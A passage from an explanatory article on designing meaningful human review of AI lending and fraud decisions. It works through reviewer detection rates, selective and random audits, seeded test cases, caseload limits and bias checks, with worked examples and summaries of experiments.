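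The lender also has to pay the reviewers. At €40 an hour, 30 people working 120 hours cost €144,000 a month, so only the reviewers who err by refusing good applicants are worth their pay. With the better model, those reviewers aren't worth their pay either. If its 500 errors are also split evenly between the two kinds, the corrections are worth €105,000, while 1,485 unnecessary refusals cost €148,500, not counting salaries.

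These are the lender's costs, which differ from the applicants'. When reviewers err only by refusing, they reverse 600 wrong rejections but wrongly reject 1,440 other applicants. Total wrong rejections rise from 1,000 to 1,840, although the lender's accounts improve. The plasterer loses much more than €100 if she can't buy her van. A lender that judges its reviewers by defaults alone will encourage them to err by refusing.

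More time per file would help, but it is expensive. Suppose the lender keeps the original model, and half-hour reviews raise the detection rate to 80 percent and lower the wrong-override rate to 1 percent. Reviewers would then correct 1,600 errors and create 480. If they err equally often on approvals and refusals, this improvement is worth €442,000 to the lender, but the 25,000 hours of work cost €1 million. The amounts at stake would have to be about 2.3 times as large for the review to pay for itself. Business loans and mortgages could easily involve such amounts, but an instalment plan on a jacket never will. Cigna's small claims were also too small to justify the cost of careful review, and batch signatures avoided that cost.

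### Why good reviewers miss rare errors

So far, we have assumed that the detection rate stays at 60 percent when the model improves. In practice it will probably fall, and part of that fall would be sensible.

A reviewer has to decide how suspicious a file must look before she overrides the AI. If she acts on slight doubts, she catches more errors but also spoils more correct recommendations. Signal detection theory treats this threshold separately from her skill, the measure d′ introduced earlier. A detection rate of 60 percent and a wrong-override rate of 3 percent correspond to a d′ of about 2.1. Keeping that skill fixed, one can calculate which threshold leaves the fewest errors:

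| AI's error rate | Reviewer's threshold | Detection rate | Wrong-override rate | Errors corrected | Errors created | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | As before | 60% | 3% | 1,200 | 1,440 | –240 |
| 4% | Best for accuracy | 34% | 0.5% | 673 | 254 | +419 |
| 1% | As before | 60% | 3% | 300 | 1,485 | –1,185 |
| 1% | Best for accuracy | 14% | 0.06% | 69 | 32 | +37 |

The lender in the example would gain about 420 correct decisions instead of losing 240 if the same reviewers overrode the AI less often, but they would then let two-thirds of its errors through. With the better model, reviewers following the most accurate policy let 86 percent of errors through, and 30 people working all month add only 37 correct decisions.

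The rarer errors are, the stronger the evidence a reviewer needs before overriding the AI, so a low detection rate does not always mean she is lazy. The calculation gives equal weight to missed errors and mistaken overrides.

Psychologists call a similar pattern the prevalence effect. People searching X-ray images of luggage for weapons, for example, tend to miss a larger share of them when weapons are rare. Someone who looks in the right place can at least see a weapon, whereas the laboratory assistant's contract was not in the summary at all.

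### Better AI and less effort

The threshold explains why even an attentive reviewer finds fewer errors, but a reviewer may also choose to stop looking. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) built a simple model of this choice and tested it on recruiters.

In the model, a job candidate is either good or bad, and the AI gives a signal s between 0 and 1. A number a, which is at least 1, describes how precise the AI is. At a = 1 the signal is useless, and as a grows it becomes perfect. If p is the share of good candidates, a recruiter who sees the signal can work out the chance that this candidate is good:

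P(good | s) = p·s^(a−1) ÷ [p·s^(a−1) + (1 − p)·(1 − s)^(a−1)]

She can follow the signal without any effort or check the candidate herself. Checking takes effort C, measured as a fraction of what a correct decision is worth to her, and always reveals the truth. It is worthwhile only if the chance that the signal is wrong exceeds C, which means P must lie between C and 1 − C. A more precise AI pushes P towards 0 or 1, so she checks less often.

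To see the effect, suppose that half of the candidates are good and that C is 0.1, so she checks whenever the AI has more than a 10 percent chance of being wrong:

| AI alone is right | Candidates she checks | Share of AI errors she catches | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 80% | 96% | 1.0% |
| 87.5% | 41% | 88% | 1.6% |
| 94% | 20% | 82% | 1.1% |
| 97% | 10% | 79% | 0.7% |

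The reviewer's detection rate falls each time the AI improves. Total errors rise at first, because she relaxes faster than the AI improves, and then fall again. A better AI can therefore lead to worse decisions, but only over part of the range of AI accuracy. She also saves a great deal of effort, and an employer that pays for her time might gladly accept an error rate of 1.6 percent instead of 1.0 percent if she has to check only half as many candidates.

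In the model, algorithm aversion improves decisions, because a recruiter who underrates the AI checks more candidates and checking never misleads her. This odd result follows from the assumption that people who make an effort are always right, which Dell'Acqua adopted to keep the mathematics simple. The assumption sets f to zero in the net-gain formula.

### The experiment with recruiters

To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through an online platform for freelancers. Each reviewed 44 job applications and decided whom to interview for a software job, based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an OECD survey that had tested people's skills, so the right answers were known. Recruiters received their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, and a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

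One group worked without AI. Each of the others had an AI that was right about 75 percent of the time, about 85 percent, or practically always, and the instructions stated its accuracy. The first 12 applications were for practice, with feedback on each answer, and the other 32 counted. The results exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| AI's accuracy alone | Recruiters followed it | Time per application | Recruiters' accuracy |
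|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 20 seconds | 72% |
| 75% | 53% | 30 seconds | 75% |
| 85% | 74% | 19 seconds | 74% |
| Over 99% | 85% | 19 seconds | 85% |

Recruiters with the 75 percent AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85 percent AI, and followed their AI's advice much less often. This supports the idea that people make less effort when the AI is better. But recruiters with the 85 percent AI took about as long as those with no AI, so the weaker AI may have increased recruiters' effort, rather than the stronger one reducing it.

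The effect on accuracy is less certain. In yes-or-no decisions, the two groups differed by only one percentage point, which chance could easily explain. The difference became borderline significant only when Dell'Acqua also counted recruiters' confidence, on a scale from 1 to 10. On that measure, the group with the weaker AI scored about 7.4 and the other group about 7.2. More experienced recruiters accounted for most of the weaker AI's benefit.

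The published averages also allow a rough estimate of the detection and wrong-override rates. With the 85 percent AI, recruiters seem to have corrected about 52 percent of its errors and wrongly overrode about 21 percent of its correct recommendations. With the 75 percent AI, they seem to have corrected about 95 percent of its errors and wrongly overrode about 31 percent of its correct recommendations. The 95 percent figure is hard to believe because recruiters working alone were wrong more than a quarter of the time, so the direction of the change in detection rate is more credible than its size.

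For an employer that cares only about accuracy, Dell'Acqua's experiment supports using the better AI without human review at least as well as it supports Dell'Acqua's own conclusion, that a company may get the best results from people and AI together by using a lower-quality AI that keeps reviewers alert. The 85 percent AI alone would have made better decisions than recruiters made with either imperfect AI, and recruiters who used it were about 11 points less accurate than it was. Even recruiters who were told, correctly, that their AI was almost never wrong departed from it often enough to lower their accuracy to 85 percent.

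Dell'Acqua's recruiters, though, saw only part of each application, couldn't speak to the candidate and got no reasons from the AI. The loan evaluators studied by Wang and colleagues, who could see more, improved on a very accurate algorithm. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, bankers and recruiters gave about equal weight to the more accurate AI and the less accurate one. Neither experiment set out to test Dell'Acqua's idea that people relax when the AI improves, but together they suggest that this doesn't always happen, and that the information reviewers have may matter as much as the AI's accuracy.

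### Bored reviewers in banks

In June 2026, Crosman reported in American Banker (*Another potential AI problem*) that bank leaders and industry observers were starting to worry about "automation complacency", in which employees stop noticing the mistakes of models that are right most of the time. Their concern doesn't establish how often this happens, but the work at the invented lender shows why it might.

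Each of its 30 reviewers gets about 1,670 files a month. If the model is wrong in 4 percent of cases, a reviewer comes across an error roughly every 1 hour and 50 minutes. If it is wrong in 1 percent, she reads about 100 files between errors, which takes about seven hours. If she misses an error, nothing happens that day, because a wrongly approved borrower may take a year to default and a wrongly rejected one will probably go to another bank.

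## Reviewing a chosen share of decisions and testing the reviewers

The lender with 50,000 decisions a month made more errors when 30 people skimmed every file than when nobody did. It could instead send reviewers only the fifth of files in which the AI is most likely to be wrong. If these 10,000 files hold 60 percent of the AI's 2,000 errors, their error rate is 12 percent, compared with 4 percent across all files. Reviewers who again catch 60 percent of the errors and wrongly change 3 percent of the correct recommendations would correct 720 errors and create 264. The lender would gain 456 correct decisions, whereas reviewing every file at the same rates lost it 240.

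Spending half an hour on each of these files takes 5,000 hours, or about 42 reviewers instead of 208. The extra time should also improve the reviews. If it raises the detection rate to 80 percent and lowers the wrong-override rate to 1 percent, as assumed earlier, the reviewers correct 960 errors and create 88. At the earlier error costs, the net benefit is about €314,000 a month, compared with €200,000 in reviewers' pay. Half-hour reviews of all 50,000 files would cost more than twice what they were worth.

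The gain depends on how well the lender ranks its files. With the original rates of 60 and 3 percent, the results would be:

| Share of all errors in the reviewed fifth | Error rate there | Errors corrected | Errors created | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12% | 720 | 264 | +456 |
| 40% | 8% | 480 | 276 | +204 |
| 20% (no better than random) | 4% | 240 | 288 | –48 |

Two models with nearly the same accuracy can differ in how useful they are for ranking decisions for review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work but only 29.6 percent of the other's. A lender choosing between models should therefore check how well each model's uncertainty predicts its mistakes.

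### Choosing the files

The simplest signal is the model's uncertainty. If the lender refuses applicants above a 6 percent risk of default, a small correction to someone's income could reverse the decision at a score of 5.8 or 6.3 percent, but would rarely matter at 1 percent.

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) tested this kind of selection with about 2,000 Americans, who judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the internet, while the AI, GPT-4o, could not, but it gave a probability that each statement was true. In two of the arrangements they tested, the AI decided alone when it was confident, and people decided when its probability was roughly between one-third and two-thirds.

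| Who decided | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| People, without seeing the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People, after seeing the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% |

Selection did better than either the AI or people alone, but it beat the AI by only 1.6 points. People helped most where the AI was unsure, and would have done better to follow it where it was confident. Agarwal and colleagues also estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, people would still decide some cases but would hardly improve the overall result. This may not hold for lending, because a better model may have learned more about Wikipedia but can't take account of an employment contract that nobody mentioned.

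Conflicting sources are another reason to send a file to a person. An AI can compare the income on a payslip with the income in the record and point the reviewer to the difference. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated three ways of selecting files for review in SNAP, the American programme that helps poor households buy food. The first ranked households by their statistical risk of a wrong payment, the second used AI to flag conflicts in the documents, and the third combined the two. Of 27 states and districts with high error rates, the combination brought 26 below the federal threshold for penalties, compared with 25 for risk scores alone and 19 for flags alone. Where both risk scores and the combination succeeded, risk scores alone typically took about seven times as much of reviewers' time.

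This study was a simulation, and no real AI read any documents. It assumed that checking a flag takes five minutes and corrects a real error 80 percent of the time, while searching without a flag takes ten minutes per part of the file and succeeds half the time. These assumptions favour the flags. The more robust finding is that flags miss errors that leave no trace in the documents, such as income from a job the applicant never disclosed. In Massachusetts, reviewers ran out of useful flags before the state reached the threshold.

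The size of the possible harm matters too. A lender can rank files by the expected benefit of a review:

benefit per hour = chance of an error × chance that the reviewer corrects it × harm avoided ÷ hours needed

Suppose a refused instalment plan for a jacket has a 15 percent chance of being wrong, and a mistake costs the customer €50. A refused van loan has only a 3 percent chance of being wrong, but a mistake costs the customer €5,000. If reviewers correct 60 percent of errors and spend half an hour on each case, an hour of reviewing prevents €9 of harm for instalment plans and €180 for van loans. A lender that counts only its own losses would give the van loan a much lower priority, because losing a good customer costs it €100.

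Finally, a customer's objection can add facts that the system doesn't have. The plasterer's 9 percent risk is well above the limit, so a lender that reviews only scores between 5 and 7 percent would skip her file unless she objected. A reviewer should see every objection, whatever the score.

The lender also has to decide what the reviewer should look at. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Should Humans Step In?*, using reviews of scientific papers that they divided into ten aspects, such as originality and rigour. Under their rule, a person judges an aspect only if that judgment matters for the outcome and the AI's assessment doesn't already predict it. Predictions that used human judgments on three well-chosen aspects were about as accurate as those that used all ten. The researchers had another AI extract these judgments from existing reviews, so the result is probably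 optimistic. A lender applying this rule would have the reviewer assess the applicant's future income, which matters a great deal and which past payslips may not reveal, rather than recalculate the instalment.

### Matching files to reviewers

Reviewers have different strengths, and each can handle only so many files. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for dividing cases among reviewers that takes both facts into account. The researchers developed it at Feedzai, which makes fraud detection software, and tested it on bank account applications, some of them fraudulent.

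First, a screening model flags suspicious applications. A second model estimates the probability that each flagged application is fraudulent, which indicates how likely an automatic decision is to be right. A third estimates how likely each analyst is to judge that application correctly. It learns from past cases and needs only one analyst's decision on each. Finally, a program assigns the whole batch at once, searching for the best total result within each analyst's limit. During training, more serious errors count for more.

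To see why the program considers the whole batch, suppose Ana and Ben can each take one more file:

| | Ana's chance of being right | Ben's chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| File 1 | 95% | 90% |
| File 2 | 90% | 60% |

If the program gave file 1 to Ana, the better analyst, Ben would get file 2, and together they would average 1.55 correct decisions. Giving file 1 to Ben and file 2 to Ana raises the average to 1.80. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022), an earlier Feedzai paper, similarly argues that an analyst who is better than everyone else at everything would ideally get only the cases that colleagues are most likely to get wrong.

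In the main test, missing a fraud cost about 17.5 times as much as refusing an honest applicant. The table counts one missed fraud as a cost of 1:

| Who decided on the flagged applications | Cost per 100 applications |
|---|---|
| Nobody: the bank refused them all | 4.79 |
| Model alone | 4.58 |
| Nine analysts and the model, at random | 4.0 |
| Nine analysts and the model, by an older matching method | 3.63 |
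| Nine analysts and the model, by the new method | 3.4 |

Better matching cut costs by 15 percent compared with random assignment, without adding staff. Alves and colleagues got similar results in most of their other tests, but in one test, where refusing honest applicants cost almost nothing, the new method did no better than random assignment.

The nine analysts were simulated, so they didn't get tired or try to please a manager. The model decided only a tenth of the flagged applications, so the test is better evidence of how to divide work among people than of how much to take away from them. A lender would also have trouble training such a system, because training requires knowing which past decisions were right.

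### Errors the model is sure about

Any selection rule can miss cases where the model is confidently wrong. The laboratory assistant's 3 percent risk is well under the limit, her documents agree with each other, her loan is fairly small, and she has no reason to object, so none of the four signals would trigger human review. Even a more sophisticated rule couldn't distinguish her file from others with the same record.

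*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) describes a review rule that missed most of an AI agent's errors. The agent investigated 60 possible frauds and got 39 right. The rule sent a case to a person if the agent asked for help or contradicted a confident verdict from another model. It selected two cases, and the agent had been wrong in both. But it missed 19 errors among the 58 cases that stayed automated, even though the researchers had designed it after seeing where the agent failed. Someone who looked only at the selected cases would have thought the rule perfect.

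The invented lender's ranking leaves 800 errors among the 40,000 files that skip review, an error rate of 2 percent. The lender can estimate this rate by auditing some of the files at random, so that confident decisions are as likely to be checked as doubtful ones. For a sample of n files with error rate p, the 95 percent margin is about

1.96 × √[p(1 − p) ÷ n]

With 1,000 files and a rate of 2 percent, the margin is 0.9 percentage points, so the audit's estimate would typically fall between 1.1 and 2.9 percent. Reviewing the files at half an hour each would take 500 hours, the work of about four people.

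This assumes that the auditors find every error. If they find 60 percent, they will report about 12 errors instead of 20. Their estimate would then be 1.2 percent, with a margin of 0.7 points, and the true rate would fall outside that margin. A larger sample makes the problem worse, since 10,000 files would produce the same wrong estimate with a margin of only 0.2 points.

Auditors can also mark correct decisions as wrong. If they do this to 3 percent of the 980 correct files, they add about 29 false errors to the 12 real ones and report a rate of 4.1 percent, twice the true figure. A lender that knows its auditors' detection rate d and false-alarm rate f can correct for both:

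true error rate = (share marked wrong − f) ÷ (d − f) = (4.14 − 3) ÷ (60 − 3) = 2 percent

But the margin grows to about 2.2 points, even if the lender knows d and f exactly. The lender would do better to have a second auditor confirm each reported error, and to give both auditors more information than the original reviewers had. The SNAP data in Chohlas-Wood's study come from audits of this kind, in which state staff interview households again and collect new evidence. An auditor who only reread the summary would approve the laboratory assistant's loan again, but could learn about her contract by phoning her.

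American mortgage lenders already combine the two kinds of check. Fannie Mae, a government-backed company that buys home loans, requires lenders to review both a random sample and files they choose for a particular reason. An older version of its rules stated explicitly that chosen files supplement the random sample but don't replace it. Lenders calculate their defect rate from the random sample. The invented lender would find a 12 percent error rate in its chosen files, three times the rate for all its decisions.

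An audit of 1,000 files directly helps few customers, because those files contain only about 20 of the 800 errors. It is more useful for finding patterns. If three of the 20 errors involve a contract that was about to end, there may be about 120 such errors among the 40,000, enough to justify adding a question to the assistant's script. Past audits can also be used to train a model to recognize which kinds of file tend to be wrong, which is how Chohlas-Wood's risk scores work.

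Audits need repeating because models, customers and the economy change. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) proposes that a bank let software act alone only while recent audits show an acceptable risk and the bank's staff can handle the remaining cases. The invented lender could decide in advance to send more files to people if the estimated error rate rises above 3 percent. In the EU, it would also need an exception from Article 22 for the decisions that people don't review.

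### Planting errors to test reviewers

To correct its audit, the lender needs to know how many errors its staff miss. It can't count those in real files, but it can estimate the rate with seeded cases, which contain errors it planted. If it mixes 100 seeded cases into the ordinary work and reviewers catch the errors in 60, the estimated detection rate is 60 percent, plus or minus about 10 percentage points.

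*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgment in science, suggests how to build such a case. The tester establishes the right answer independently, keeps a verified copy and introduces one known change. A lender could take a closed file with a confirmed income of €3,000 a month, change the figure in the AI's summary to €2,000 and leave the bank statements unchanged. The reviewer should find the conflict and say where it is, because a reviewer could override the refusal for an unrelated reason without finding the error.

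The lender needs unaltered files with settled answers just as much, to measure how often reviewers change correct recommendations. If reviewers wrongly change three of 100, the true rate could plausibly be between 1 and 8 percent. A rate of 1 percent would be excellent, but 8 percent would cancel nearly all the benefit of review, so the lender should use several hundred of these files.

The detection rate applies only to the kind of error the lender planted. Reviewers who find every mistyped income may still not notice when the assistant failed to ask a question. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an experiment in which 36 people supervised an AI that wrote code. They felt confident while missing hidden defects, because they ran general checks instead of looking for evidence of a specific fault. Lenders should therefore model the errors they plant on those that audits, appeals and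 defaults have revealed. To test whether reviewers notice a missing question, lenders could have a colleague play the customer and answer if the reviewer calls.

Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted files from an odd name, a recent date or a customer with no history at the bank. Suppose they find the errors in 60 of the 100 planted files, including 20 they recognised as tests. They then found errors in only 40 of the 80 files they took for real, so their detection rate in ordinary work is 50 percent. The lender could reduce this problem by using altered copies of old files, retiring each one after a few uses and asking reviewers afterwards which files they suspected. It must also remove every planted file before it can affect a real customer.

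Alternatively, a second person can re-check real files. If a lender hired outside reviewers, an older edition of Fannie Mae's *Beyond the Guide* told the lender to re-check 10 percent of the reviewers' work each month for missed or incorrect findings. This avoids artificial files, but it counts only the errors the second person notices.

Secret tests can damage trust, so the lender should tell reviewers that it uses seeded cases, but not which files they are. It should also be careful about judging individuals. If 100 seeded cases are split among 42 reviewers, each gets two or three, and missing two out of two is little evidence of carelessness. A reviewer who handles 240 files a month, 12 of them seeded, would need more than eight months to review 100 seeded cases.

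Comparing reviewers on their real files can be unfair too. If a system gives the hardest files to the best analysts, their accuracy will look worse than that of colleagues with easy files. Alves and colleagues suggest regularly giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases and evaluating them on those.

### Judging a file before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who sees "refuse" first may look mainly for reasons to refuse. In the fact-checking experiment, people who decided on every statement put in roughly a tenth less effort when they saw the AI's estimate. They were still more accurate with it (72.3 percent compared with 68.9) because the information in the estimate outweighed the loss of effort. When the AI decided the cases it was confident about, hiding its estimate from people made almost no difference to accuracy. This suggests that a lender can withhold the recommendation on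 the doubtful files it selects with little loss of accuracy, but might lose accuracy by withholding it on every file.

Agarwal and colleagues never showed some participants the estimates. A lender can also show reviewers the recommendation after they record a first judgment. The evidence for this is mixed. It reduced over-reliance in Buçinca's experiment, but the German savings bank's bankers, who also judged each loan first, did not give measurably better advice after seeing the AI's rating.

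Even if the order doesn't improve decisions, it lets the lender see how the AI influences its reviewers. Suppose reviewers judge 70 of 100 seeded cases correctly at first, but only 60 after seeing the AI's wrong recommendation. The recommendations have caused a net loss of ten correct answers. If the first judgments are also poor, the reviewers probably need more information or training.

The lender has to hide more than the final recommendation from reviewers. They should read the original documents before any AI-written summary, because a summary that opens with "unstable income" already suggests an answer. Reviewers may also guess that a file is suspicious because the system selected it. Mixing in the random-audit files would make that guess less reliable.

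### Limits on daily caseload

The ICO's *Human review*, part of its guidance on AI, asks organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload and enough time for each task. For the invented lender, 120 hours a month is about six hours a day, or 12 half-hour files. There is little evidence for any exact limit. Loan officers in Zhejiang did slightly worse at busy hours, but nobody there varied how many files they received. *PixSim* (2026) cites FALCON, a method for assigning fraud cases that accounts for analysts' fatigue.

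A daily limit works only if the lender decides what happens to the files above it. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes a cap on the total time reviewers spend in each period, so that a rush of cases lengthens the queue instead of shortening each review. The 42 reviewers can handle 10,080 files a month, barely more than the 10,000 they receive. If they receive a tenth more, the backlog grows by 920 files every month until the lender hires four more reviewers or selects fewer files.

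*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) describes a system that automatically accepts a higher risk of error and sends reviewers fewer cases when they are short of time. This keeps the queue under control, but an application that would get a human review in a quiet week might get none in a busy one. The lender should at least record each change in the accepted risk and audit the additional files that skip review.

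### Checking for discrimination across many decisions

A reviewer who sees 12 files a day can't compare groups of customers, so someone else has to. Gaube and colleagues divide this work in an example about AI that evaluates video job interviews. One person checks individual applicants, for instance to see whether the software misheard an accent. Another watches for changes in the ratings of different groups over time, and each reports problems to the other.

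In lending, the second person should compare at least three things across groups: who gets selected for review, which recommendations reviewers override, and the final decisions. Selection can itself be unfair. If the model was trained on few applications from self-employed women, its recommendations for them may be uncertain more often and so go to review more often. These women then wait longer for an answer but also get more human attention.

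Overrides need their own check because Gaudeul and colleagues found that professionals' choices followed their preferences for certain groups with or without an AI. Suppose a model refuses loans to 400 men and 400 women, and reviewers then approve 30 percent of the men and 20 percent of the women. The 10-point gap has a margin of error of about 6 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The men may have brought better evidence, though, so the next step is to compare the reviewers' written reasons and the later repayments.

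Measuring bias can also help the lender choose which files to review. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) found in a test that reviewing the 5 percent of decisions with the highest measured bias reached 55 percent of the candidates whom bias had harmed, while reviewing a random 5 percent reached 6 percent. This method would miss harm that the measure doesn't capture, so it can't replace the comparison of groups.

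### Telling meaningful review from nominal review

Four measures together give a lender a fairly good picture of its reviews:

| Measure | Where the lender gets it | Typical result of a nominal review |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Seeded cases | Close to zero |
| Wrong-override rate | Unaltered files with settled answers | Also close to zero |
| Time per case | Logs of documents opened and calls made | Seconds |
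| Outcomes after overrides | Repayment of loans that the AI would have refused | Hardly any overrides to follow |

A single measure can mislead. A reviewer who approves every decision never wrongly overrides one, so the wrong-override rate means little without the detection rate. Very short review times are strong evidence that a review was nominal, but long ones don't prove that it was thorough, because a file can stay open while the reviewer is away.

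Outcomes show whether reviewers improve on the model's predictions. Suppose they approve 400 applicants whom the model rejected, with an average estimated default risk of 9 percent. If that estimate is accurate, about 36 will default. If only 20 do, chance is an unlikely explanation, and the reviewers have probably picked out the better risks. The lender can't check its refusals this way, because refused applicants have no loans to repay. Fraud teams have the same difficulty with the payments they block, which is why *PixSim* uses simulated payments that the researchers know to be fraudulent or legitimate. Lending to some refused applicants would help, but in the EU a lender may do so only if they seem likely to repay.

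Reviewers can meet an override quota without reading anything, although managers may prefer one because it is much easier to check. If reviewers change the decisions in 500 of the 10,000 selected files at random, they will correct about 60 errors and create about 440.

A quota also stays the same when the model improves. With half-hour reviews, the lender's staff now override about 10 percent of the selected files, and most of those changes are right. Suppose a better model reduces the errors in these files from 1,200 to 300. Equally good reviewers would correct 240 errors and make 97 mistaken changes, for an override rate of 3.4 percent. To meet a 10 percent quota, they would have to change another 663 decisions, of which at most 60 were wrong to begin with.
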